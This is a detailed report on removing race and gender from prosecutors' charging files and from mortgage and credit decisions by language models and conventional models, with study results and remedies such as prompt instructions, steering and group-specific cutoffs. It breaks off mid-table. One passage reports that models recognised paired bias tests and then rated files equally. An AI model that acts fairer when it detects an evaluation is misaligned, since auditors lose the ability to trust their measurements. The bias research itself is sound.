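Struniawski and colleagues never removed gender from the indictments. Doing so would take some work in Polish, because past-tense verbs and the word for "accused" change with the person's gender. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) applies a similar method to Chinese cases and varies many more details, including wealth, sexual orientation, and the judge's age, gender and ethnicity. Varying a detail does not show what deleting it would do.

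### What blind review did to prosecutors' decisions

Unlike a language model, a prosecutor who has read the full report will remember it when reading the redacted one, so researchers have to compare different prosecutors or different cases.

Robertson, Baughman and Wright (2019), in *Race and Class*, randomly assigned 467 prosecutors to versions of an invented case that varied the defendant's race and social class or left both out. They found no detectable effect on the prosecutors' decisions. Prosecutors may not respond to an invented case as they would out of habit in a busy office, but Walia and colleagues describe the research on real charging decisions as mixed.

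Prosecutors piloted blind review on thousands of real cases in San Francisco and Yolo County, according to the Computational Policy Lab. They followed the kind of two-stage review that California later made compulsory. Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) report in *Blind Justice* that the software did not substantially alter charging rates. They had expected this because they found little evidence that prosecutors in the jurisdiction they studied had previously treated people differently by race. A 2017 study cited by Axios also attributed San Francisco's racial disparities mostly to causes other than charging decisions.

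Yolo County's experience was similar. In Route Fifty's *County DA pilots race-blind charging algorithm* (2021), the district attorney said he had seen no sign that prosecutors changed their decisions after learning the person's race, though his office had not yet released results. Law360 later described a study of the county that found no statistically significant difference in charging by race.

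These results don't show that blind review fails. If prosecutors in these offices were already ignoring race, hiding it could not have changed much. Blind review might have a larger effect in a biased office, and offices that volunteer for a pilot may be the ones with the least bias to correct.

A randomised trial should give a better answer. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) planned to assign 49,000 cases at five sites to blind review or the usual procedure, according to *Blind Justice*, the trial's public registration. *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors' Decisions Race-Blind?*, an interview published by the trial's funder, Arnold Ventures, mentions up to a dozen offices in Missouri, Washington and California. Random assignment makes the two sets of cases alike on average, so if the gap in charging between Black or Hispanic arrestees and everyone else is smaller under blind review, the review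 is the likely reason.

The trial also measures side effects. Without names and neighbourhoods, prosecutors might feel less empathy and charge more people of every race. Because they must explain any change to their first decision, they might also choose the one they are least likely to have to reverse. Walia and colleagues suggest that in a county where most arrestees come from one disadvantaged group, prosecutors may assume that every redacted report is about a member of that group and treat everyone more harshly.

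Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently concluded, but they gave no results. They calculated an 81% chance of detecting the effect if Black and Hispanic arrestees were charged at a rate 2.75 percentage points higher than white arrestees were and blind review removed nine-tenths of that gap. If the gap at these sites was as small as the pilots suggest, the trial could find no effect even if blind review narrowed it.

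## Loan decisions without race and gender

Researchers have studied the effect of hiding race from a language model more closely for loans than for criminal charges. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024, revised August 2025), Bowen, Stein and colleagues tested mortgage decisions with race stated, with only a name or a city to suggest it, and with none of these. They thought mortgages were a demanding test because the models' training text includes the lending laws, which might have taught the models to ignore race. They did not expect banks to use a general-purpose model for underwriting.

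### A thousand applications in six versions

The researchers took 1,000 real applications for 30-year home loans from the public HMDA data for 2022. The data lack credit scores, so the researchers assigned scores of 640, 715 and 790. They made six versions of each application, one for each combination of two races and three scores. Each version also gave the loan amount, property value, income, debts and state. In April 2024, they ran all 6,000 versions through GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. For each one, the model had to output a decision on whether to approve the loan and an interest rate between 3% and 10%, in half-point steps.

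The researchers estimated the effect of race with a regression:

y = β₁ × credit score + β₂ × Black + φ + u

Here y is the model's answer, either the approval (1 or 0) or the interest rate. "Black" is 1 if the file describes the applicant as Black and 0 if it describes the applicant as white, and u is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The loan fixed effect, φ, is a separate constant for each of the 1,000 applications. It accounts for everything the six versions of an application share, such as income and property value, so β₂ is the average difference in y between the Black and white versions of the same application.

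Because the researchers assigned race themselves, nothing else in the file was related to it. Deleting the race line would make the Black and white versions identical, so the gap would disappear. These files can therefore show how strongly a model reacts to a stated race, but not whether deleting it would close the gap for real applicants, whose finances and addresses vary with race.

### When the file stated race

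GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants. It also recommended interest rates for Black applicants that were 0.35 percentage points higher. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points would have reduced the chance of approval by the same amount, and lowering it by about 30 points would have raised the interest rate by the same amount.

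The gaps were wider for riskier applicants. At a credit score of 654, the estimated gaps are 13.3 percentage points in approval and 47 basis points in the interest rate. On the average loan of $334,000, that rate difference would cost a Black borrower about $35,700 in extra interest over 30 years.

The team also ran the applications with no race line. Compared with those, describing the applicant as Black lowered approvals by 7.7 percentage points and raised the interest rate by 30 basis points. Describing the applicant as Hispanic lowered approvals by 1.2 points and raised the rate by 12 basis points, while describing the applicant as white raised approvals by 0.8 points and lowered the rate by 5 basis points. Removing the label would therefore have helped Black applicants far more than it would have hurt white applicants.

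Seven other models available in 2024 judged the same 6,000 files. In this table, positive figures mean that Black applicants did worse:

| Model | Approval gap (points) | Interest rate gap (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 version | 31.9 | 47 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.8 | 24 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.5 | 35 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2024 version | 8.3 | 37 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.1 | 19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.3, not significant | 24 |
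| GPT-4 | −0.3, not significant | 9 |
| Llama 3 8B | none (approved everyone) | 7 |

All eight models recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, but three showed no significant approval gap. Two of those three, the Llama models, approved almost everyone, which left little room for a difference. An auditor who checked only approvals would have missed the disparity in interest rates in all three.

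Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, gave no usable answer for about a quarter of the Black versions, even after up to ten attempts, but it answered almost all of the white ones. Its 9.8-point gap excludes the unanswered cases. If those count as denials, Opus approved about 84% of the white versions and 55% of the Black ones.

When the team repeated the GPT-4 Turbo test in July 2024, the gaps had grown to 13.5 points and 44 basis points, so an audit of a commercial model may be out of date within three months.

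### When only a name or a city suggested it

Next, the team replaced the race line with a name that more than 80% of people in an earlier survey had perceived as Black or as white. In a separate test, they left out the name and added a city. For each state, they compared the cities with the largest and smallest shares of Black residents, among those with more than 50,000 people.

| What GPT-4 Turbo saw | Approval gap (points) | Interest rate gap (basis points) |
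|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 | 35 |
| Name only | 1.3 | 10 |
| City only | 0.3, not significant | 6 |
| None of these (real borrowers, adjusted for credit risk) | not tested | 5.5, not significant |

An average gap of 10 basis points can reflect a larger increase for some applicants, because the model could only change a rate in half-point steps. For example, the gap would be 10 if one applicant in five with a Black name got a rate half a point higher and the rest saw no change.

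The city figure probably understates the effect that a city like Detroit would have on the model, because in twelve states the two cities tested differed by less than 5 percentage points in their share of Black residents. The difference was much larger in Georgia, where Stonecrest is 92% Black and Alpharetta is 10% Black. Names and cities also suggest class, which may explain some of the measured effect. The team never put a name and a city in the same file, although a real application would include both.

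### Real borrowers with race left out

To get real borrowers' credit scores, the researchers matched HMDA records to loan data from Freddie Mac, a government-backed company that buys mortgages, and drew 1,000 loans made in 2022. GPT-4 Turbo recommended an interest rate for each loan twice, once with the borrower's true race in the file and once without it. Neither version included a name or city.

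| Black borrowers' extra interest (basis points) | Race stated | Race left out |
|---|---|---|
| Before adjusting for credit risk | 68 | 30 |
| After adjusting for credit score, debts and loan-to-value ratio | 43 | 5.5 |

Deleting race narrowed the gap by 37 or 38 basis points, whether or not the researchers adjusted for credit risk. The remaining gap was mostly due to Black borrowers' lower credit scores and other measures of risk. After adjusting for these, the gap was 5.5 basis points, which was not statistically significant.

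This is consistent with the tests of names and cities. The race-blind files contained little besides financial details and the state, so GPT-4 Turbo had little to infer race from. The adjustment also covered the main details the model used to set rates, so not much of a gap could remain. If a lender deletes the race line from Latoya Washington's file but leaves her name and "Detroit" in it, the file is more like those in the name and city tests.

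The race-blind result is also too imprecise to rule out gaps as large as those from names and cities. Its 95% interval runs from about −4 to 15 basis points, which includes gaps of both 6 and 10 basis points. Based on the published averages, only about 55 of the 1,000 borrowers were Black. Lenders had approved every loan in the sample, so the test doesn't measure gaps in approvals, and it leaves out many of the riskier applicants, for whom the gaps in the other tests were widest.

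The blind recommendations predicted which borrowers would fall behind on payments better than the real lenders' pricing did, but they added no significant predictive power beyond credit scores.

Bowen and colleagues also argue that charging Black borrowers more would not have been profitable, because they fell behind on payments about as often as other borrowers. The evidence for that is thin. The estimated difference was 1.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to 9 points, which is wide given that only about 10% of all borrowers fell behind.

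### Stated gender

GPT-4 Turbo treated men and women almost identically when the file stated their gender, so deleting the gender line would have changed very little. Women's approval rate was 0.5 percentage points higher and their interest rate 0.5 basis points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. The test used 6,000 files, enough to rule out an approval gap much larger than 1 percentage point or an interest rate gap much larger than 2 basis points.

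The test covered only GPT-4 Turbo and did not use gendered names. When Cyberey and colleagues later tested a small Llama model on German credit profiles, changing the stated gender had almost no effect, but changing the name had a larger one. GPT-4 Turbo's result might have been different if the test had included names such as "Latoya".

Age affected loan decisions more than gender did. Applicants aged 70 were approved 1.6 percentage points less often than applicants aged 30, and their interest rates were 17 basis points higher. An audit limited to race and gender would have missed these differences.

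### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models have produced different results, although no newer test repeats the mortgage experiment. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, tested what happens when gender and ethnicity fields are missing but names remain. Twenty models had to choose between two people for 12 desirable outcomes, such as a promotion, a university place or a mortgage. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders or ethnicities swapped.

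The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time when given both a name and a gender field, and 54.1% of the time without the gender field. Deleting the field therefore removed only about a third of the excess over 50%. Rozado thinks the names still signaled gender. The preference for women was statistically significant for mortgages when the field was present, but he reports the effect of deleting the field only for all 12 situations together.

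The models chose white candidates very slightly less often than others when an ethnicity field was present. Without the field, they chose the four groups at roughly equal rates, even though the names remained.

The models Rozado tested had to choose one of two applicants, so these figures are not approval rates. A lender can approve both, and a forced choice between two good files can turn a slight preference into a decision. The models chose the first person listed 57.2% of the time, a slightly larger effect than that of being a woman. Language models also wrote all the documents.

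In a test of single loan files, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*) put 12 invented credit files under 40 names each and gave them to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Approvals did not differ significantly by race or gender. On a five-point rating scale, files with Black names scored 0.045 points higher than files with white names, but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

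Models may behave better on such tests when they recognise them. When Vohra and Ravikiran presented identical files side by side under different names, the models usually identified the request as a bias test and always ranked the files equal. But when the researchers asked the models openly about the purpose of a request to judge a single file, none of the answers mentioned bias. The absence of a gap in the single-file judgments is therefore harder to attribute to the models recognising a test.

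In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage test, Gemma 3 also showed no approval gap between Black and White names, though its internal representations of the two groups of names differed.

The 2024 finding that Black names had a lower approval rate therefore does not hold for the newer models tested, although Bowen and colleagues had warned that it might persist in future models. Their finding on gender may not hold either, since 2025 models favoured women when forced to choose.

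None of these newer tests covered interest rates, which is a serious gap because rates were where all eight of the 2024 models treated Black applicants worse. The newer tests also didn't add race alone to an individual loan file. Bowen and colleagues had added no newer models when they presented their study in January 2026, so their figures for stated race are out of date and are not a sound basis for estimating how a current model would behave.

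### Credit models trained without race or gender

A conventional credit model does not learn associations from general text, but it can still misjudge a group's average risk if it is trained without race or gender. Coots and colleagues found this in their December 2025 audit of about 80,000 personal loans. The lender earned less on loans to Black borrowers than on loans to borrowers of other races, and more on loans to women than on loans to men.

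Their test compares profits because default rates can mislead. In an invented example, a lender makes ten one-year loans of $100 to each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 20% | 35% |
| Borrowers who repay nothing | 1 | 2 |
| Money collected | 9 × $120 = $1,080 | 8 × $135 = $1,080 |
| Return | 8% | 8% |

Group B defaults twice as often, but its higher interest rate exactly offsets the extra defaults, so the lender has priced both groups accurately. If only one member of group B had defaulted, the lender would have collected $1,215, a return of 21.5%, and group B would have been paying too much for its risk. Borrowers with real loans repay monthly, and some repay early, so Coots and colleagues calculated an annual rate of return from each group's combined payments.

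The researchers considered other explanations for the unequal profits. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups, so loans to them should have earned slightly more, not less. These borrowers might also have shopped around and accepted only good offers, but the pattern remained when the researchers estimated what would have happened if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer.

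Errors remained in the risk estimates. The researchers found them in the blind model they trained as a substitute for the platform's own, and the platform's actual prices suggested similar errors. Among borrowers paying the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

A model can make such errors even if its developers make no mistakes. If 300 men and 100 women have identical files, and 12% of the men and 8% of the women will default, a model that cannot tell the men from the women will predict a default rate of 11% for everyone (44 of 400). That is 1 percentage point too low for the men and 3 points too high for the women. The error is larger for the smaller group because the overall rate is closer to the larger group's rate.

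This happens only if the groups differ in something that affects repayment but is missing from the file. Coots and colleagues suggest that one such factor might be whether borrowers have friends or relatives who can help in a crisis, but they could not determine the cause.

Adding estimated race and gender to the substitute model corrected the group averages, though fair lending law does not allow lenders to do this. The AUC, which measures how well the model ranks borrowers by risk, rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, so a lender checking only accuracy would have seen little reason to worry about leaving race and gender out. But adding them would have lowered approval rates by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and 0.5 points for men, and raised them by 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would have risen by 0.8 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men.

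Leaving race and gender out of the conventional model helped Black borrowers and hurt women because the model lacked information that those labels would have supplied. With GPT-4 Turbo, leaving out race mainly helped Black applicants by removing a penalty triggered by the label itself.

The audit used estimated race and gender, which may have made the gaps look smaller than they were. It also tested only the price of loans, so a lender could turn away minority applicants at random, price the remaining loans accurately, and still pass.

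### A lender in Southern Europe

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) reports wide gaps between groups in conventional models trained on 20,000 applications to a digital lender, even though no sensitive attribute was an input. With a logistic regression, the disadvantaged group got favourable decisions at 0.67 times the rate of the comparison group, a measure called the adverse impact ratio. Among people who merited approval, the gap in approval rates was 16.5 percentage points. A neural network ranked applicants by risk more accurately, with an AUC of 0.792 compared with 0.734, but its adverse impact ratio was worse, at 0.58.

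One of the published figures is a warning sign. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. Since 15.2% of the borrowers defaulted, a rule that gave everyone a 15.2% risk would score

0.152 × (1 − 0.152) = 0.129

The logistic regression scored 0.162, so its probabilities were less accurate than giving every applicant the same probability. Training may have inflated the predicted risks by giving extra weight to defaults, which are rare. The model could still have ranked applicants fairly well, as its AUC suggests, but a lender should not use those probabilities to set interest rates. The adverse impact ratio is less affected, though it depends on the cutoff for approval.

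Alcarva also defines the disadvantaged group by a mix of ethnicity and socioeconomic position. Poorer applicants would probably get fewer approvals from any credit model, so the ratio of 0.67 does not show how much of the gap is related to ethnicity. The study is better evidence that a gap can remain after sensitive attributes are removed than of the size of any ethnic gap.

### Bank statements, letters and call notes

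Except for Rozado's, the language model tests above used short files of mostly financial details. Lenders have less need for a language model with such files, because conventional models usually predict repayment from them at least as well. They have a stronger reason to use one for documents that conventional models cannot read, such as bank statements, an applicant's letter explaining a missed payment, or an employee's notes of a phone call. Race and gender are also hardest to remove from these documents.

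The nearest evidence on bank statements comes from *MortarBench*, a test of mortgage assistants. Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) added a transfer from a named person to invented bank statements and asked seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin. The models flagged 15.7% of transfers from people with English names and 74.0% of those from people with non-English names.

Some of the non-English names were in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, which an American bank statement is unlikely to contain. But when the researchers wrote those names in Latin letters, the models still flagged 52.9% of them. They also flagged 46.4% of Spanish and French names. GPT-5.5 flagged no names written in Latin letters, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged almost all the non-English ones and 40% of the English ones.

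In these statements, the revealing name belonged to someone who had sent the applicant money, so deleting the applicant's own name would not have prevented the flag. An underwriter who saw the flag might ask the applicant for extra paperwork about a deposit from her aunt. Toles and colleagues did not ask the models for a credit decision, though, and they asked a question that encouraged the models to guess. They used only ten names per language. Some of the researchers work for Tidalwave, a mortgage technology company that helped fund the study and had an interest in showing that its method for reducing such errors works.

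The closest evidence on letters is Priest's study of consumer complaints, in which writing style caused small differences in remedies between groups. GPT-4o-mini's gaps by education and social status were four to seven times more strongly associated with vocabulary, grammar and politeness than with relevant content, such as the evidence a complaint cited. A letter about a missed mortgage payment would contain the same kinds of cues, but we don't know whether they affect loan decisions as much.

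Even this indirect evidence is missing for call notes. The notes may contain an applicant's dialect in quoted speech and the employee's impressions, such as "sounded confused". Any prejudice in those impressions would remain after race and gender were deleted.

No published study appears to have tested removing race and gender in live lending, with real documents, real decisions and repayment records. A lender could start by giving a model its past applications, first complete and then redacted, which would not affect any applicant. Mortgage lenders are well placed to do this because the law already requires them to ask for applicants' race and sex.

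## Reducing the gaps that remain

A lender may still find a gap between groups when it tests a model on past applications with race and gender deleted. Its options for reducing that gap depend on how much of the system it controls. It can rewrite the prompt for any model, but it needs labelled cases to correct the model's answers and an open model to change its internal numbers. Some remedies also require each applicant's race or gender at the moment of decision, so the lender would have to use the information it deleted.

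### Instructions in the prompt

Bowen and colleagues repeated their mortgage test on GPT-4 Turbo, adding the instruction "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. This eliminated the 8.5 percentage point approval gap between Black and white applicants and reduced the interest rate gap from 35 basis points to 14. Among applicants with a credit score of 654, the interest rate gap fell from 47 basis points to about 17. White applicants' approval rate barely changed, and their average interest rate fell by 11 basis points, compared with 32 for Black applicants.

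A more legal wording, "Make sure you comply with the Fair Lending Act and ECOA", was less effective, closing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap. No federal law is called the Fair Lending Act, and the wrong name may have weakened the instruction. Neither test measured whether the instruction made the model better or worse at predicting repayment.

Both tests stated the applicant's race. A lender needs an instruction least in that case, because deleting the race line would have eliminated both gaps. The 14 basis points that remained are also more than the 10 that a name alone produced without an instruction.

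Bowen and colleagues did not test their instruction with names or cities, so their result is little evidence of how it would affect hidden proxies. A model can disregard a race line because it is a single labelled item, but to disregard "Latoya" or "Detroit" it would have to suppress an association that nothing in the file marks as racial. In the advice tests by Tonneau and colleagues, dialect changed a model's answers even though the model never identified anyone as Black from dialect. It is unclear what an instruction about bias would do in such a case. A lender could test the instruction on names by running the same named files with and without it and comparing the two gaps.

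Other small changes to a prompt can reverse a gap. Cook and Kazinnik prompted the open model Mistral 7B to act as a white or Black loan officer. When the prompt gave only an applicant's credit score and race, the model set rates for Black applicants 31 basis points higher than for white applicants in the white officer role and 37 basis points lower in the Black officer role. With fuller applications, Black applicants' rates were higher in both roles, by 14 and 7 basis points respectively. Cook and Kazinnik worry that instructions may mask bias without removing it.

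*Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested several hand-written instructions, including "Ignore sex completely when making predictions", on four models. Some helped some models, but the researchers struggled to find one that worked on all four.

### Solved examples and self-correction

Adding solved examples to the prompt gives the model something more specific to follow. Liu and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 in 2023 with 50 examples per prompt. They also tried flipping the examples' labels, so that a high earner was labeled a low earner, to counter the model's existing associations with each group.

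The table shows the size of the equal opportunity gap, in percentage points, between men and women when the models predict income, and between Black defendants and everyone else when they predict re-offending.

| | Income gap | Accuracy, women and men | Re-offending gap | Accuracy, Black and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute stated, no examples | 48.3 | 90%, 74% | 33.4 | 66%, 66% |
| Attribute deleted, no examples | 27.3 | not given | 15.7 | not given |
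| 50 ordinary examples | 27.1 | 90%, 78% | 21.4 | 63%, 64% |
| 50 examples with flipped labels | 3.7 | 68%, 61% | 7.7 | 48%, 41% |
| Fine-tuned on the training data | 7.1 | 92%, 80% | 14.8 | 61%, 62% |

Flipping the labels nearly closed both gaps, but it did so by training the model on wrong answers. Among defendants who did not re-offend, the model had wrongly predicted re-offending for 44% of Black defendants and 11% of others. With flipped labels, these rates rose to 52% and 60%, and the model was less accurate than a coin toss. On the German credit data, the gap grew from 3 to 17 points, although the study describes the method as reducing bias on every dataset.

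Deleting the attribute narrowed the income gap about as much as 50 ordinary examples did, and it narrowed the re-offending gap more than the examples did. Fine-tuning narrowed the income gap further, with no loss of accuracy. But a model fine-tuned on past decisions or arrests will also learn any bias in those records. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these methods might rank differently on a current model.

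Cherepanova and colleagues looked for gentler methods, using models from 2024. Their aim was to equalise how often men and women received the favourable prediction, and they left gender in the input throughout. They tried four approaches:

- A language model writes a one-sentence fairness instruction, sees how earlier versions scored and tries again, for 100 rounds.
- The prompt includes solved cases that resemble the applicant and share the applicant's gender. The researchers vary the share of favourable answers among them, separately for men and women.
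- Training adjusts 50 units at the start of the prompt directly as numbers, with a penalty for treating men and women differently. This "soft prompt" requires an open model.
- The model judges 40 people at once, compares the rates for men and women, and changes some answers if they differ by more than 15 points.

These are some of the results for predicting income from census records. The ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one, so 1 means equal rates.

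| Method and model | Accuracy | Ratio of selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised instruction, Llama 3 8B | 77% → 77% | 0.78 → 0.94 |
| Optimised instruction, Mistral 7B | 83% → 81% | 0.36 → 0.55 |
| Chosen examples, Mistral 7B | 83% → 80% | 0.36 → 0.93 |
| Soft prompt, Mistral 7B | 83% → 75% | 0.36 → 0.90 |
| Self-correction, Claude 3 Sonnet | 79% → 73% | 0.50 → 0.98 |

These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers chose the instructions partly by their selection rates on the same cases they used for the reported results. Error rates can also differ widely between groups even when selection rates are nearly equal. On New York income data, the chosen examples raised Mistral's ratio of selection rates between men and women from 0.86 to 0.99, but a similar ratio for error rates fell from 0.89 to 0.59.

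Self-correction and choosing examples by gender both require knowing the applicant's gender at the moment of decision. The researchers acknowledge that self-correction may also give two similar people different answers. For example, an applicant could lose a loan because of who else was in the batch.

Still, batches are useful because a group's approval rate depends on many decisions, which a model cannot take into account when it reads one file at a time. In *Few-Shot Fairness*, Chhikara, Vedula and colleagues (2024) therefore give the model a batch with everyone's group visible and instruct it to satisfy a stated definition of fairness. They shuffle each batch several times and take a vote, since the order of the cases can affect the answers. They count a batch as fair to groups if the groups' rates of favourable predictions are within 20 points of each other, so the lender with the 15-point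 gap in approval rates would pass without changing anything.

### Adjusting a revealing field

Sharma proposes a compromise between keeping a proxy and deleting it. The length of an applicant's credit history helps predict repayment but also reveals age, since only an older person can have a 40-year history. A lender could record every history longer than 20 years as 20, which would hide the most revealing values and keep the rest.

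Sharma's adjuster generalises this by learning a separate correction for each person. If x is the revealing field, the model receives

x + g(other fields)

where training chooses the function g to minimise

D(x + g, Z) + λ × (size of g)

Here Z is group membership, and D is the highest share of group members in any band of the adjusted field, which Sharma's proxy test measures. The weight λ determines how strongly the adjuster penalizes large corrections. A high λ leaves the field nearly unchanged, while a low λ lets the adjuster move people between bands until no band reveals much about group membership.

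On artificial data, the method reduced D by 35% to 72%, and every field that had failed the proxy test then passed. For the fields that were most useful for prediction, it kept 68% to 90% of the AUC that deletion would have lost. Sharma also adjusted education, the field that the proxy test had flagged in the Californian census data:

| Version of the education field | Bayes factor of the most revealing band | Share of the AUC gain kept |
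|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.16 | 100% |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 2.40 | 89% |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 1.45 | 77% |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 1.23 | 51% |
| Random noise added | 2.61 | 11% |
| Deleted | 0.97 | 0% |

The adjuster did much better than adding noise, which blurs both useful and revealing information. But the field could improve AUC by only about 0.01, so many lenders might delete it instead.

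The protection may also be weaker than it looks, because the model receives the adjusted field along with the other fields the adjuster used to calculate the correction. A flexible model could in principle learn the correction and subtract it to recover the original value. Sharma's test would not detect this because it examines one field at a time. An auditor should therefore also test all the fields together, before and after the adjustment.

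Sharma tested the method on conventional models, and it does not transfer easily to a prompt. An adjusted level of schooling may fall between two real ones, and a name such as "Howard University" can't be adjusted like a number. For text, Sharma suggests using a classifier to flag revealing passages and then rewriting them, for instance by turning dialect into standard English. Researchers have done little to test whether such rewriting preserves the meaning, and in a police report it would alter the evidence.

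### Correcting the answers of a closed model

A lender that can use a language model only through another company's servers can still correct its predictions. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) do this by training a small second model on the probabilities the language model produces. Their test cases include the COMPAS records with race and sex removed.

For each defendant, they ask whether the person will re-offend. They then ask what the person's race is, first supposing that the person re-offends and then supposing the opposite. Multiplying the answers gives a probability for every combination of race and outcome:

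P(race, outcome | file) = P(outcome | file) × P(race | outcome, file)

Two races and two outcomes give four numbers per defendant. The researchers correct these numbers using cases where the race and outcome are known, then train the second model to predict the outcome while limiting the gap between groups. In effect, the second model can apply a higher risk threshold to people who probably belong to the group that would otherwise have more false positives.

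The method generally balanced accuracy and fairness better than leaving the predictions uncorrected, for GPT-4o and three open models. The loss of accuracy depends on how much a lender chooses to give up for a smaller gap. Correcting the language model's answers also worked better than training a fair model directly on the census table when there were fewer than about 1,000 labelled records, but direct training worked better with more.

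Leaving out the guesses about race or gender generally made the results worse on the census records but did no harm on COMPAS, probably because the guesses there were poor. Even after correction, the COMPAS guesses about race were right only 66% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

This remedy does not need a person's recorded race at the moment of decision, but it usually works by estimating their race. A lender that deleted race from its files and then used the same model to estimate it would have trouble claiming that its decisions ignore race.

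### Changing the model's internal state

A lender using an open model can try to weaken the model's internal signal for race. Cook and Kazinnik wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the words "Black" and "white" and recorded the model's internal numbers for each sentence. From the differences, they extracted a single direction, called a control vector. Adding a multiple of this vector while the model processes an application changes how strongly the model represents race. Tripathy and Buckmann used similar steering to create a disparity.

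They searched for the multiple, between −0.2 and 0.2, that brought the interest rates for otherwise identical Black and white applicants closest together. The table gives the average difference in basis points, whichever applicant it favoured:

| Model | Race stated | University instead of race |
|---|---|---|
| Command R | 23.5 → 12.8 | 22.1 → 17.4 |
| Command R+ | 17.6 → 12.0 | 12.2 → 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 → 6.1 | 3.6 → 3.2 |
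| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.4 → 9.5 | 16.2 → 7.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.0 → 3.9 | 1.3 → 1.3 |

Cook and Kazinnik report a reduction of up to 70%, and 33% on average across all their tests. In this table, the average reduction is about 45% when the file stated race but only 22% when race had to be inferred from a university. The remedy was therefore less effective in the situation a lender faces after deleting race. Every test left at least one pair of applicants with different rates.

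Even these reductions may be overstated, since the researchers appear to have used the same 197 profiles to choose the multiple and to measure its effect. They say the model's overall performance is unimpaired, but their results cover only the gaps, not whether the new rates predict repayment better or worse.

The method also changes only one group's applications, so the lender must know which applicants are Black or white when it sets their rates. It can close a gap by changing either group's applications. In one demonstration, the researchers altered the white applicants' applications until their rates matched those of the Black applicants. This would have raised rates for white applicants with low credit scores without lowering them for any Black applicant.

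A version that treated everyone alike would avoid the first problem. Cyberey and colleagues' steering formula first moves every file to a neutral point, whatever the applicant's group. However, they used it to audit models and did not test it as a remedy.

### Using race or gender openly

Several of these methods use the attribute indirectly, which raises the question of whether using it openly would be better. Suppose the lender with 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 75%. Among the applicants it turns down, 40 from A and 50 from B have predictions between 65% and 75%, and 70% of them would repay in each group. The lender could use the attribute openly by lowering the cutoff to 65% for group B alone, or it could lower the cutoff for everyone.

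| | 75% for everyone | 65% for group B only | 65% for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in A | 450 | 450 | 490 |
| Approved in B | 240 | 290 | 290 |
| Creditworthy but turned down in A | 60 | 60 | 32 |
| Creditworthy but turned down in B | 70 | 35 | 35 |
| Loans not repaid | 60 | 75 | 87 |
| Equal opportunity gap, in points | 12.5 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

Lowering the cutoff for group B alone closes the equal opportunity gap. Fifty more people in B get loans, of whom 35 will repay and 15 will not. If the lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $3,000 on each unpaid one, the change costs it $10,000. No one in group A loses a loan, but the lender still rejects 40 people in A who have the same predictions as the 50 newly approved people in B, and 28 of those 40 would have repaid. If the lender had money for only 690 loans, it would have to reject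 50 applicants in A whom it would otherwise have approved.

Lowering the cutoff for everyone costs $18,000 and leaves a gap of 5.8 points, but it does not require anyone's group.

Group-aware calibration corrects the predictions separately for each group and leaves the cutoff unchanged. It narrows the gap in errors when the model overestimates the risk of the group it turns down too often. In the loans that Coots and colleagues studied, it would have raised approvals for women but lowered them for Black applicants. Separate cutoffs and calibration can therefore have opposite effects. In the worked example, group B's borrowers already default more often than group A's, and the lower cutoff widens that difference.

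The legal objection is strong in the United States, where deciding a loan by race or sex is disparate treatment even when it is meant to close a gap. For-profit lenders can no longer use special purpose credit programs to avoid this restriction. A prosecutor's office that used different cutoffs for Black and white suspects would have to justify them under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

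The objection in principle is that two people with the same risk should get the same answer. This is a strong objection to the separate cutoffs in the example, because 70% of the people in the disputed band would repay in either group. It is a weaker objection to calibration, because if women repay more often than men with the same score, a lender that ignores gender is already treating equal risks differently. Someone may still object that a woman who is going to default should not get a cheaper loan just because other women repay.

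Biased outcome labels are another argument for separate cutoffs. If police arrest members of one group more readily, a predicted risk of re-arrest overstates their risk of offending, and a higher cutoff for that group could offset the error. But an auditor would have to know the size of the bias to choose the cutoff, and the records needed to measure it may themselves be biased.

A common compromise is to use race or gender in training and testing but withhold it from individual decisions. Sharma's adjuster works this way, and so does a lender that compares several models and picks the one with the smallest gap between groups. Two applicants with identical files then get the same decision. Sharma notes that it is unsettled whether this approach is legal. Regulation B's new wording on intentional proxies may add to the doubt.

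The compromise also has a practical drawback. A model that learns to narrow a racial gap without using race as an input has to rely on details that correlate with race. It may therefore favour anyone whose file resembles that of a typical member of group B, and do little for members of the group whose files do not.

### What to try first

It makes sense to start with remedies that are cheap and easy to reverse and that don't depend on anyone's race or gender. A lender or prosecutor's office should try them one at a time so it can tell which ones worked.

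| Remedy, in order | Race or gender needed for each decision? | What to check first afterwards |
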